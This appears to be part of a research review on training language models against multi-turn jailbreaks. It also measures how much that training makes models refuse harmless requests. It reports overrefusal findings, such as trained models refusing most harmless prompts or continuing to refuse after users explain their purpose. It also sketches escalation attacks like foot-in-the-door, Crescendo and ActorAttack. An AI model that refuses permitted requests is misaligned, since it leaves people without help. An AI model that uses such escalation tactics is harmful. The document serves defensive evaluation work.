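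The case for self-play would be much stronger if a self-play attacker kept finding new escalation strategies after an untrained attacker had run out, with the self-play attacker's training counted in its budget. If both ran out at about the same point, developers could instead train on recorded conversations from a strong untrained attacker.

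## Do the gains carry over to escalation strategies absent from training?

Even an attacker that keeps finding new attacks during training will miss some that people think of after the model's release. A defence therefore has to work against attacks it never trained on. Many studies test this, but an "unseen" attack can be new in four different ways:

- The requests are new. A familiar attack program pursues harmful goals that were not in the training data.
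- The model is new. Researchers take training data or a recipe developed on one model and use it on another.
- The attack program is new, so different software plans and writes the conversation.
- The strategy is new, so the conversation moves towards harmful content in a way that no training example did.

FITD was one of two attacks kept out of TRACE-Reasoning's training, but the model had learnt to recognize the strategy FITD uses. The name is short for "foot in the door", the technique of getting someone to agree to something small before asking for more. Gradual escalation is one of the 11 cues that the model learns to look for, and Miah and colleagues base that cue on the 1966 psychology study of the technique.

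The harmful requests in the tests below generally differed from those in training, so the last column lists what else was new.

| Defence and model | Attack in the test | ASR before | ASR after | New besides the requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train, Llama-3.1-8B | Six programs other than X-Teaming, average | 72.2% | 42.1% | Programs |
| MUSE-D, Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 1.0% | Program |
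| MUSE-D, Llama-3-70B | The search attack used for training | 44.5% | 5.5% | Model |
| MUSE-D, Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 14.5% | Model, program |
| TRACE-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B | Five programs used for training, average | 79.0% | 12.5% | Nothing |
| TRACE-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B | FITD | 80.8% | 20.0% | Program |
| TRACE-Reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B | AMA | 48.3% | 19.2% | Program, perhaps strategy |
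| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-3B | X-Teaming | 88% | 62% | Program, strategy |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | X-Teaming | 88% | 80% | Program, strategy |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | X-Teaming | 76% | 66% | Program, strategy |
| TRACE-Erasure, four models | Seven multi-turn attacks, average | 56.4% | 28.9% | Programs, strategies |
| X-Boundary with single requests only, Llama-3.1-8B | The same seven attacks, average | 59.9% | 60.9% | Programs, strategies |
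| GPT-5.6 | Held-out prompt injections | not given | 11% to just under 50% | Tasks, some kinds of attack |

TRACE-Erasure's row leaves out a fifth model, Qwen-3.5-27B, because its published figures from before training repeat those of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Defences trained on conversations

Yan and colleagues generated MUSE-D's training conversations with Llama-3-8B. The conversations worked almost as well on the much larger Llama-3-70B, but helped less on Qwen2.5-7B, which comes from a different model family.

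Training on the risky early turns helped Qwen most against ActorAttack, a program it had not seen. ActorAttack's success rate was 38.5% after standard DPO and 14.5% after MUSE-D, whereas the two methods differed by only seven percentage points on the search attack. But the two attack strategies overlap, because ActorAttack approaches a goal through related people and things, and the search attack also broadens the topic.

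The same models did less well against some single-message disguises that have little in common with the training conversations. Attacks that hide the request in computer code succeeded against Llama-3-8B 27.5% of the time before training and 26.0% after. On Qwen, the success rate of attacks in other languages stayed at about 75%. The training did help in other cases, such as PAIR, whose success rate on Qwen fell from 19% to 2%.

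Miah and colleagues tested the XGuard-Train model against six programs besides X-Teaming. Its ASR fell by 36% against X-Teaming and by an average of 42% against the others. One would expect a smaller drop against the others if the training conversations protected only against the program that produced them. However, X-Teaming plans varied conversations, so its strategies probably overlap with those of the other programs.

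Results also vary widely around the average. ICON, which places a harmful request in an authoritative setting, succeeded against the untrained model 86.7% of the time and still succeeded against the XGuard version 65.0% of the time. It succeeded 80.0% of the time against Red-Queen-Guard, a defence trained on another collection of multi-turn attacks, but only 1.7% of the time against TRACE-Reasoning, which had ICON in its training data.

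Over all seven attacks, TRACE-Reasoning had an average ASR of 14.5%, compared with 31.4% for the best rival and 74.9% for the untrained model. The rival, STAIR, trains a model to reason about the safety of individual prompts. Five of the seven attacks were in TRACE-Reasoning's training data, and most of its lead comes from them:

| | TRACE-Reasoning | STAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Five attacks in TRACE-Reasoning's training, average | 12.5% | 35.2% |
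| FITD | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| AMA | 19.2% | 20.0% |

Each attack had 120 goals, so the difference is five goals on FITD and one on AMA. TRACE-Reasoning's gains over the untrained model carry over to both attacks, but there is little evidence that reasoning about a whole conversation helps more against them than reasoning about single prompts. But STAIR achieved its results by refusing many more harmless requests, so TRACE-Reasoning is still the better defence.

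Miah and colleagues also estimated the effort needed for each successful attack by dividing the attacker's average effort per goal by the ASR. After training, each success took 6.5 times as much effort with FITD and 3.1 times as much with AMA. For the five attacks used in training, the effort increased by a factor of 5 to 122.

The recipe worked equally well on Qwen3-8B, where the average over the seven attacks fell from 77.0% to 13.8%. This is good evidence that the recipe transfers to another model, but adds little evidence about new strategies because the attacks were the same.

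### Self-play against conversations and prompt injections

Self-RedTeam trained only on single messages, so it saw no multi-turn strategies in training. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced X-Teaming's success rate by 30% on the 3-billion-parameter model, but only by 9% and 13% on the two larger models. It reduced the success rate of PAIR, which also adapts but sends a single message, by more on all three models, from 29.7% to 14.8%, from 30.5% to 18.5%, and from 21.8% to 10.8%. X-Teaming's success rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a test with 50 goals. If so, the 7-billion-parameter model resisted only four more goals than before. Wen and colleagues also found small gains against X-Teaming when they tested Self-RedTeam and MAGIC.

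The results for GPT-5.6 are stronger, but they concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues held out from training the stronger half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area of work (such as web search), and the whole area of agentic coding. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 withstood more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89%. No model could reach 100% in some of the tests because they contain labeling errors and ambiguous tasks.

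In a separate exercise, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 repeatedly and revise its attacks, and its success rate stayed below 4%. However, GPT-Red had supplied some of GPT-5.6's training attacks, and no one had retrained it specifically to beat the finished model. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection written by people, after an inspection corrected one grading error. These people had written the attacks for other models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

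### TRACE-Erasure against seven attacks

TRACE-Erasure is a demanding test of transfer because its 400 training examples contain no conversations. Li and colleagues compared it with seven other training methods on five models and seven multi-turn attacks, and it had the lowest attack success rate for every combination of model and attack. Its mean rate across models and attacks was 28.98%, compared with 51.88% when the best of the other methods is chosen separately for each model.

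X-Teaming still succeeded 53.96% of the time on average, ranging from 34% on Llama-3.1-8B to 77% on Qwen-3.5-9B. Suppressing harmful answers therefore does not reliably stop a determined multi-turn attacker.

Two of the seven attacks replayed fixed messages from earlier conversations. TRACE-Erasure's mean ASR was 17% on these two and 34% on the other five, which adapted to its replies. Replayed messages are a weaker test because they were written in reply to another model. If the model being tested refuses at the second turn, the third message may make no sense.

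The attacks were also not entirely held out, because Li and colleagues chose the method's settings on Llama-3.1-8B using results from the same benchmarks. Raising the number of suppressed positions and alternative tokens from 10 to 20 increased the mean ASR on that model from 27% to 47%. Similar settings gave means between 27% and 34% on the other four models, so the gains do not depend on tuning each model separately. But the settings could suit those seven attacks better than others.

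Training on single requests raised the mean attack success rate (ASR) in conversations for five of the seven rival methods on Llama-3.1-8B and for all seven on Qwen-3.6-27B.

#### Why X-Boundary did worse than in its own study

X-Boundary, one of the rival methods, left Llama-3.1-8B slightly more vulnerable than before. ActorAttack's success rate fell only from 58.2% to 57.3%, whereas in the original study it fell from 58.5% to 16.5% on Llama-3-8B.

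The two results are compatible because the training data differed. Li and colleagues trained every method on the same 400 single requests. This fairly compares what the methods can do with those data, but it leaves out the answers to ActorAttack's questions and the sensitive but harmless material that the original X-Boundary used.

The missing conversations cannot fully explain the new result, because Lu and colleagues' own version without them still reduced ActorAttack's success rate to 36.5%. That version used a different set of answers. In the 400 examples, 21 of the harmful answers are empty, so a suppression method has nothing to suppress in them. X-Boundary's default schedule for shifting from erasing to retaining may also not suit a different training length. The new result shows that X-Boundary's success depends on its data and settings, but does not contradict the original finding.

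### Are conversations just repeated tries?

Each turn gives an attack another chance to succeed, so some of the apparent strength of multi-turn attacks may come from the number of tries rather than from any effect of earlier turns on the model.

Repeated independent tries can match some of the high success rates reported for multi-turn attacks. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that its attacks succeeded 86% of the time over five turns, compared with 35% in a single turn. If five independent tries each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The attacks in *PsychJail* (2026) mostly succeeded within the first two turns, before much history had built up, although the attacker's training rewarded early success.

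*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks under two budgets. The larger budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges. The smaller one allowed 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. On GPT-5, the smaller budget cut X-Teaming's success rate from 57% to 32% and Chain-of-Attacks' from 81% to 46%, while Crescendo's stayed at about 24%. Much of X-Teaming's success therefore depends on how many tries it gets.

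They then gave two attack generators repeated runs at the same goals. The X-Teaming generator used a different strategy in every run, while the Crescendo generator kept the same strategy and relied on random variation in the wording. The Crescendo generator reached a high success rate sooner, but the two finished with similar rates. An attacker therefore doesn't need many strategies if it can try one good strategy with many different wordings. But every run was a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that single messages would have worked as well.

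#### How much of Self-RedTeam's result this explains

Repeated tries can also make a useful defence look weak. When the risk per try is small, multiplying it by a factor r changes the overall success rate approximately to

new ASR = 1 − (1 − old ASR)^r

A defence that halves the risk of each try would lower a 30% ASR to about 16%, but an 88% ASR only to 65%. X-Teaming's high starting point may therefore be one reason why Self-RedTeam seems to do so much less against it than against PAIR. Estimating r from the PAIR results gives 0.45, 0.56 and 0.46 for the three models, which leads to these predictions:

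| Model | X-Teaming before | Predicted after | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 62% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 48% | 66% |

Repeated tries can fully account for the result on the smallest model. On the other two, X-Teaming did better than predicted. With only about 50 goals, chance could explain the gap on the 7-billion-parameter model, but it less easily explains the 18-point gap on the largest. Different judges scored the two attacks, so this is only a rough check. It suggests that X-Teaming has some advantage over single messages beyond the number of tries.

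#### Evidence that the history matters

Some requests, such as one to make the last answer more detailed, make sense only with the earlier turns. Researchers disagree about whether those turns also make a model more likely to give harmful help that it would refuse if the user asked for it in a single, complete request.

Yan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that the gains carry over. They placed messages from single-message attacks after a conversation produced by their search. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate rose from 38.2% to 64.6% for requests hidden in code and from 14.2% to 36.4% for PAIR's messages. The message came from the same attack in both cases, so the added conversation is a likely cause of the increase. However, the search tried many conversations to find effective ones, which gave the attacker extra tries.

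In *MultiBreak*, conversations succeeded more often than single messages when each got one try. Some messages that look harmless alone became effective attacks within a dialogue. However, a different program wrote the single messages, so the attacker differed as well as the format.

Two other findings suggest the same conclusion. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a weakened internal signal of harm, and Salmani and Lewis saw a decline even when the user's messages became milder.

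An attacker also learns from the model's replies, which helps even if the model retains nothing from earlier turns. This probably explains why consecutive queries worked better than independent ones in Wallace and colleagues' experiment, since the defender started afresh each time. In an ordinary conversation, the attacker learns from the replies while the conversation history also affects the model.

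#### What each explanation implies for training

If success comes mostly from repeated tries, developers should focus on making the model less likely to fail on any single message. Training on single requests could be enough, and a service could also limit tries, for example by suspending accounts. The remaining risk would still grow with the number of tries. Miah and colleagues tested TRACE-Reasoning on Llama against AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-message attacker that develops its own strategies. The attack succeeded on 11.7% of goals within three tries and 38.3% within ten. If tries were independent and the risk were the same for every goal, the three-try rate would imply about 34% within ten.

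If the attacker's learning matters most, a defender needs to train against an attacker that can query it and revise, as GPT-Red does.

If the history itself weakens refusals, the training data should include conversations, preferably ones that contain the defender's own earlier replies, as MTSA's does. Alternatively, suppression has to work after histories that were not in training. TRACE-Erasure roughly halved the mean ASR without training on any conversations, which shows that this is partly possible.

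Repeated tries explain much of the difference between published single-turn and multi-turn figures, but the experiments with added context are hard to explain unless the conversation history also matters. Developers would be unwise to train on single requests alone, because most of the methods that Li and colleagues trained that way did not make Llama any safer in conversation.

### How judges, turn limits and weak attackers distort the figures

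An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker, the budget and the judge as well as the defence. Owiredu-Ashley's ADVERSA pilot from March 2026 has only one conversation for each pairing of model and goal, which is too few to rank models, but it is more useful for showing how such tests go wrong.

#### Judges

ADVERSA's three judges agreed on all four successful attacks. They disagreed mostly about whether a reply was a flat refusal or a softer one, which doesn't affect the attack success rate. In several other rounds, though, a single judge would have produced a false result that the median of three avoided.

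Each judge saw only the latest reply and the attacker's goal. This keeps the scores for each round separate, but a judge can miss harmful help that the model gives in pieces over several turns. The judges were the same three models the attacker was testing, so each scored its own replies as well as the others'. Owiredu-Ashley had too little data to tell whether this made them lenient or harsh.

A permissive judge can greatly inflate an attack's measured success rate. Zhang and colleagues rescored attacks that had each been scored by their original judge, this time counting a success only when three judges agreed. On GPT-5, FITD's success rate fell from 71% to 12%, while Crescendo's fell from 24% to 19%. Requiring agreement may miss some real successes, but FITD's original figure depended on a permissive judge.

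A judge's false alarms inflate attack success rates more in longer conversations. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, independently each time, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail in 3% of conversations with three replies and about 50% of those with 70. X-Teaming used about 70 turns per goal in Li and colleagues' tests, and their judge made at least one such mistake, marking a reply as a success even though the judge's own explanation described a refusal. They do not estimate how often this happened. Given the 34% ASR on Llama, independent false alarms could have occurred in at most about 0.6% of replies there, but even a rate of 0.3% would noticeably raise the ASR. Judge error may therefore account for part of X-Teaming's remaining success against TRACE-Erasure.

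#### Turn limits

The seven attacks in that comparison had different turn budgets. RACE used about three turns, Crescendo ten and X-Teaming 70. If the risk were the same on every turn, TRACE-Erasure's mean ASRs would correspond to about 6% per turn for RACE and 1% for X-Teaming. RACE may therefore be the more efficient attack per turn, although it succeeded only 18% of the time. Constant risk is a simplification, but the calculation shows why a ranking by ASR can reverse when budgets are equal.

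The turn limit can also affect how strong a defence appears. A model that gives harmful help at the sixth turn instead of the third would pass a five-turn test but fail a ten-turn one. Reporting the ASR after each turn would reveal the delay.

#### Weak attackers

Many language models refuse to write attacks, which can make the defender look safer than it is. GPT-4 refused about 85% of Owiredu-Ashley's requests for attacks in preliminary tests, so he fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write them. That model still refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini, and those turns counted towards the limit even though Gemini had received no attack.

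The attacker also strayed from its goal. In early runs of up to 30 turns, it began to copy the defender's friendly tone after about the fifteenth turn and eventually thanked the defender for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift and attributes it to the attacker's training on single messages. For the main test, he limited conversations to ten turns and instructed the attacker to stick to its goal.

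Drift is another possible explanation for the pilot's most encouraging finding, that models tended to settle into refusal in later rounds. The defenders may have recognized the attack and become firmer, or the attacker may have become less effective. The reply scores alone cannot distinguish between the two.

A fixed attacker can be weak for the less obvious reason that it has not adapted to the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against 12 defences, which suggests that results like those in this section could change considerably once attackers adapt.

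### A test that would separate the explanations

Suppose developers finish training a defender and freeze all its settings. People who had no part in the training then invent new escalation strategies, and independent reviewers check that none of these strategies appears in the training data. Other researchers retrain several attack programs against the finished defender and reserve a separate set of harmful goals for the test.

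Each attacker pursues the same goals under three conditions:

- It sends separate messages and gets no feedback.
- It reads every reply and revises its next message, but the defender sees each message without the earlier ones.
- It holds an ordinary conversation, in which both sides see the full history.

The attackers get the same number of replies in each condition, say 20, and the same amount of computation, including for retraining. They can optimize their attacks for each condition, since a message that works well in a conversation may be useless alone. Any rise in success rate from the first condition to the second measures the value of learning from replies, and any further rise in the third measures the value of the history. Running the same test on the model before its safety training would show which of these advantages the training has reduced.

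The same test must include harmless conversations. These should match the attacks in subject and length and include increasingly detailed follow-up questions, and the defender should have no way to tell which part of the test it is in. Without these conversations, a model could score well by refusing whenever a conversation becomes long or technical.

Several judges not used in training would read whole conversations, and people would check every reported success and a sample of the failures. The test would also need about 200 independent goals for each defence, more than most studies use, to distinguish an ASR of 20% from one of 10% with reasonable reliability.

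If a defender withstood separate messages but failed in conversation, developers would have a clear reason to train it on conversation histories. If it failed about equally often in all three conditions, they would do better to reduce the risk of each reply and limit how often an attacker can try.

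## What do firmer refusals cost people with harmless requests?

A lower attack success rate means little unless researchers also measure how the same training changed the model's answers to harmless requests. They have tested for these changes less thoroughly than for attacks, and mostly on small open models.

### How researchers measure overrefusal

Most models refuse a few harmless test prompts even before extra safety training, so only the rise in the overrefusal rate is due to the defence.

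XSTest has 250 harmless questions handwritten to look dangerous. It also has 200 similar questions that are harmful, so a model can't do well overall by answering everything. Liu and colleagues mention a concern that its prompts are too easy for newer models. OR-Bench and PHTest use language models to generate their prompts, so they can be much larger. OR-Bench also includes 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything.

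All three tests give the model a single question with no earlier conversation. Training on attack conversations could teach a model to refuse whenever a conversation becomes long and technical. Such a model could still score well on these tests, even if it refused a nurse who had been asking about overdoses for half an hour.

Refusal rates on harmless requests don't show what happens after a refusal. When a person explains the question and asks again, some models help and others keep refusing. The rates can also miss evasive answers, which can count as compliance even if they contain nothing the person needed.

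### What the trained defences refused

*X-Boundary* has one of the broadest comparisons. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with five methods and measured refusals on the three tests above and a similar one, OKTest.

| Training | ActorAttack ASR | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.50% | 6.80% | 9.00% | 8.00% | 13.67% |
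| SFT | 19.50% | 27.20% | 42.33% | 22.00% | 57.33% |
| DPO | 17.50% | 20.00% | 28.33% | 17.33% | 41.00% |
| Suppression loss | 38.50% | 10.80% | 15.00% | 13.33% | 35.33% |
| Circuit breaking | 16.50% | 23.60% | 27.67% | 36.00% | 52.00% |
| X-Boundary | 16.50% | 8.40% | 14.00% | 8.00% | 28.67% |

After supervised fine-tuning or circuit breaking, the model refused more than half of PHTest's harmless prompts. X-Boundary matched circuit breaking's attack success rate with far fewer refusals, but it still doubled the refusal rate on PHTest.

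The measured increase in refusals of harmless requests depends heavily on the test. Circuit breaking looks worse than SFT on OR-Bench but better on the other three tests. A developer who used only OR-Bench would conclude that X-Boundary causes no extra refusals of harmless requests. The OR-Bench and PHTest percentages are consistent with samples of 300 prompts, so a rate near 20% is uncertain by almost five points either way. This uncertainty is too small to explain the large differences in the table.

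Refusing more often doesn't always make a model safer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the suppression loss raised the refusal rate on PHTest from 5.6% to 85.3%, but ActorAttack succeeded 38.0% of the time. X-Boundary lowered ActorAttack's success rate to 17.5%, with a PHTest refusal rate of 15.0%.

Latent adversarial training produced the most extreme result. When Liu and colleagues compared it with Self-RedTeam, it almost eliminated harmful answers, but Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 231 of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest (92.4%) to answering one (0.4%). On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance with harmless questions fell from 94.8% to 55.2%, so the loss varies greatly between models and perhaps between training settings.

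#### The last few points of safety are the most expensive

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with TRACE-Erasure at several settings of its gradient penalty and measured refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts. The last column below shows the rise in refusals divided by the fall in mean ASR, both relative to the previous row.

| Penalty radius | XSTest refusals | Mean ASR, seven multi-turn attacks | Extra refusals per point of ASR |
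|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 5.48% | 59.87% | |
| 0.01 | 12.15% | 31.32% | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 17.23% | 27.14% | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 22.93% | 25.61% | 3.7 |
| 0.2 | 47.52% | 23.63% | 12 |

The first step nearly halves the attack success rate and raises refusals of harmless requests by about seven percentage points. The last step lowers the attack success rate by only two points and more than doubles those refusals. Li and colleagues used 0.05 in their main tests, but 0.01 looks like the better choice for a model that ordinary people will use.

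Refusals rise as the penalty gets larger, which is odd because the penalty is supposed to limit side effects. Scores on general ability tests changed little, with MMLU accuracy falling only from 67.63% to 66.16% between the smallest and largest radius in the table. A developer who checked knowledge and reasoning but not refusals could easily choose the wrong setting.

Methods that refuse harmless prompts at similar rates can differ in how well they protect against attacks. Two rival methods had about the same overrefusal rate as TRACE-Erasure at its mildest setting but gave less protection. W-DOOR, which gives the tokens of a refusal different weights, refused 11.75% of the harmless prompts and had a mean attack success rate of 59.28%. X-Boundary, trained on the same data, refused 12.84%, and its attack success rate was no lower than the untrained model's.

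Attack tests can also count some overrefusals as successful defenses. In one of Li and colleagues' example conversations, a user asks which common criticisms of political leaders are most often directed at the current president. The trained model refuses and describes such criticism as illegal or harmful. The judge recorded a failed attack, which lowers the attack success rate, although Li and colleagues present the case as overrefusal.

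### A worked example

Refusal rates and ASRs don't show how many people a defence affects, because harmless conversations greatly outnumber attacks. Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are attacks and 50,000 are harmless but on sensitive subjects. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the service's model behaves like Llama-3-8B in the *X-Boundary* tests.

SFT lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 58.5% to 19.5%, or by 39 points, which prevents 390 of the 1,000 attacks. It raised OR-Bench refusals from 8% to 22%, or by 14 points, which adds 7,000 refusals among the 50,000 harmless conversations. That makes about 18 needless refusals for each attack prevented. In general the ratio is

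(harmless sensitive conversations / attacks) · (rise in overrefusal / fall in ASR) = 50 · 14/39 ≈ 18

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it names.

| Assumption | Attacks prevented | Extra refusals | Refusals per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 390 | 7,000 | 18 |
| 100 attacks | 39 | 7,000 | 179 |
| 10,000 attacks | 3,900 | 7,000 | 1.8 |
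| Attacks like Crescendo | 260 | 7,000 | 27 |
| Harmless requests like PHTest's | 390 | 21,830 | 56 |
| Rise in refusals one tenth of OR-Bench's | 390 | 700 | 1.8 |
| X-Boundary instead of SFT | 420 | 0 | 0 |
| X-Boundary, requests like PHTest's | 420 | 7,500 | 18 |

The Crescendo row may be the fairer estimate of protection, because the SFT training conversations came from ActorAttack. The row with a tenth of the rise may be closer to ordinary use, because OR-Bench consists of prompts that models tend to refuse. But people often ask more than one question. If each harmless conversation contained five such requests and the model refused each independently, 71% of conversations would include a refusal after SFT, compared with 34% before. That would be 18,500 more conversations with a refusal, or 47 for each attack prevented.

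The number of attacks prevented may also be too high, because an attacker who fails can start again or switch to another model. Each needless refusal, however, has already left someone without an answer.

Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on both these ratios and how much harm a successful attack does compared with a needless refusal. At 18 to one, the defence is worthwhile if the attack does more than 18 times as much harm, which is easily true of help with a nerve agent but not of help with writing an insult. A developer therefore has good reason to accept many more false refusals about weapons than about rude language, but a single overrefusal rate averages over both.

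### Evidence that the cost can be reduced

Self-RedTeam includes harmless seed prompts to discourage overrefusal. Liu and colleagues found that compliance with harmless XSTest requests rose slightly on all four standard models they trained, for example from 92.4% to 94.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. But compliance with harmless WildJailbreak requests that look like attacks fell on all four. On Llama it fell from 98.4% to 93.6%, so the model refused four times as many of these requests as before.

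The harmless seeds probably account for much of this result, but the main comparisons don't include a version without them. In those comparisons, the Llama version without hidden reasoning answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests that resemble attacks, compared with 93.6% for the full method. For a copy of Llama with its refusals removed beforehand, the figures were 47.0% and 80.6%.

This comparison overstates the effect of reasoning, because the full method also includes SFT on ordinary answers. On Qwen2.5-14B, where the two effects can be separated, compliance was 94.8% without reasoning, 95.5% with reasoning, and 96.9% with both reasoning and SFT. Each change helped a little, but this model had no serious problem to begin with.

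On the same Qwen model, training on fixed prompts plus SFT left compliance with harmless requests at 98.8%, about two points higher than self-play did. However, self-play made the model more resistant to disguised harmful requests.

Miah and colleagues report that TRACE-Reasoning averaged 93.3% compliance on overrefusal benchmarks. This result and the model's low attack success rate are the best evidence so far that a model can resist persistent attackers and still answer most harmless requests. But its sensitive but harmless training conversations came from OR-Bench prompts, which would give it an advantage on any test built from the same collection.

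WaltzRL (2025), which Liu and colleagues list among concurrent methods, trains the two models to cooperate on a safe and helpful answer instead of rewarding one for making the other fail. This removes the attacker's reward for provoking needless refusals, but also its reward for finding new attacks. Combining cooperation with adversarial training may therefore work better than using either alone.

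GPT-Red, the largest self-play system, adds little evidence on this question. Wallace and colleagues write that their tests of GPT-5.6 covered overrefusal, but their paper gives no figure for it in the main text or the appendices.

### Safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that uses the reward Yuan and colleagues describe, which multiplies an answer's helpfulness by its safety. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to classify a request and then either answer fully or decline. Safe completions instead bases the reward on the answer, so the model can help fully, help partly, or decline and suggest something safer.

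A question about which cleaning products produce toxic gas could come from someone who wants to avoid an accident or someone who wants to cause one. Instructions for producing the gas receive no reward, and a bare refusal receives little. A warning about which products to keep apart, with advice on what to do after exposure, receives much more, and the model can give it without determining the person's intent.

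This type of answer can do well on both kinds of test. It doesn't necessarily raise the overrefusal rate, because it isn't a refusal. It doesn't necessarily raise the attack success rate (ASR) either, because redirection to a safe alternative and general safety information counted as failed attacks in Li and colleagues' attack tests.

Safe completions help less when the useful part of an answer is also the dangerous part. A toxicologist who needs exact quantities, for example, gets only a general warning. In a long conversation, the judge would also have to consider earlier turns, as TurnGate does, because several partial answers that are each safe can add up to a harmful one.

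### What happens after the first refusal

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become more helpful once a harmless user explains a suspicious request. Their April 2026 benchmark, CarryOnBench, starts with 398 requests that look harmful, each paired with a harmless purpose. For example, a user who asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media is studying marketing.

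A program planned the follow-up messages and Gemini 3 Flash wrote them in natural language. Some messages clarify the purpose of the request by explaining it, asking again with the purpose included, or moving to a related subject. Others only complain about the refusal, rephrase the request or acknowledge the reply. The 5,970 planned conversations have 4 to 12 messages, half from the user and half from the model. In a check of 425 user messages, most annotators judged 82.1% to be natural.

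Besides counting refusals, Zheng and colleagues made a checklist of the information the person needed for each harmless purpose, with 18 items on average. They removed items that could help with misuse. Another model checked which items the replies provided. A separate judge rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counted as harmful. The table has results for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Useful items, first reply | Useful items, purpose given at the start | Useful items, after clarification | Harmful first reply | Any harmful reply, with clarification |
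|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

The models had more useful information than they gave in their first replies. A test of first replies alone would rank GPT-OSS-120B as the least useful of the 14 models, although its usefulness rose more than most once the user explained. The increase in harmful replies also varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 became much more useful with only a small rise in harmful replies, while Qwen3-Next-80B gave at least one harmful reply in almost two thirds of conversations.

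Thirteen of the 14 models provided more useful items when the user clarified the request over a conversation than when the user stated the purpose at the start and got one reply. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that building up context over a conversation works better than stating the purpose immediately. But the conversations averaged four replies, and each reply could cover more of the checklist. A fairer comparison would also let the user who explained immediately ask follow-up questions.

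The extra replies also make the safety figures harder to compare, because the last column is based on the worst reply in a conversation and the column before it on a single reply. Conversations without any clarification provide a partial control. GPT-5.4's average harm score for the worst reply was 1.4 after the first turn. By the end it was 2.1 without clarification and 2.7 with it, so about half of the increase occurred even when the user explained nothing.

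#### Does a firm first refusal keep the conversation safer?

Zheng and colleagues grouped conversations by how much useful information the first reply contained. Conversations that began with a hard refusal, meaning a reply with no useful information, ended with about the same harm scores as those that began with a partial or fairly complete answer. With clarification, the average score for the worst reply was between 3.0 and 3.3 in all three groups. They conclude that starting with a hard refusal gives no lasting safety advantage.

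This result is good evidence that a stern first answer doesn't prove a model is safe. The first reply may still matter for safety, because the groups differ in how useful that reply was, not how harmful. In a separate analysis by the same researchers, a safer first reply predicted a safer conversation. The users were also honest and had harmless purposes, so the result provides little evidence about whether a hard refusal discourages an attacker.

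The user's next message mattered more. Each clarifying message raised the share of useful items over a conversation by about ten percentage points. Explaining the purpose worked best because it made the next reply much more useful, with a harm score only 0.32 above the model's average. Repeating the request with the purpose included was about as useful but raised the harm score by 0.84.

Users who complained or rephrased their requests got replies that were less useful than average and no safer. Replies to messages like "I see, okay" were even less useful. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as models becoming more suspicious of a user who pauses, but a simpler explanation is that such messages contain no question to answer.

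### Is the trade-off inherent?

Part of it probably is. Suppose that a harmless user and an attacker send exactly the same conversation, and that both need the same dangerous detail. A model that sees only the text has to treat them alike. If p is the chance that the sender is an attacker, H the harm from helping one and B the benefit of helping a harmless user, answering is better than refusing only if

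(1 − p) · B > p · H

In the worked example there were 50 harmless conversations for every attack. If nobody could tell the two apart, refusing would make sense only when H was more than 50 times B. No training method can remove this conflict, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

Most of the costs in this section come from how the researchers trained the models, not from such cases. At the same attack success rate (ASR), the same model refused 52% of PHTest prompts after circuit breaking and 29% after X-Boundary. At its mildest setting, TRACE-Erasure had roughly half the ASR of another method that refused just as often. A model that answers only one of 250 harmless questions has clearly learnt something much cruder than the difference between harmful and harmless.

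Zheng and colleagues argue that much of the remaining conflict comes from ambiguity that a conversation can resolve. But an explanation helps only if attackers are less likely to give one. If 60% of harmless users would explain their purpose and 20% of attackers would invent one, an explanation cuts the odds that the user is an attacker to a third of what they were. Zheng and colleagues took the purposes in their benchmark from examples that people had checked, which ensures that the simulated users are harmless. A model in use has no such assurance, as GAO's covert tests showed.

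Safe completions avoid some of this problem because the best answer to an honest user and to an attacker is often the same. The conflict remains only for information that an honest user needs and an attacker could misuse. Better refusal training can't provide evidence of who is asking for that information, but a service could check, for example by verifying laboratories and giving them wider access.

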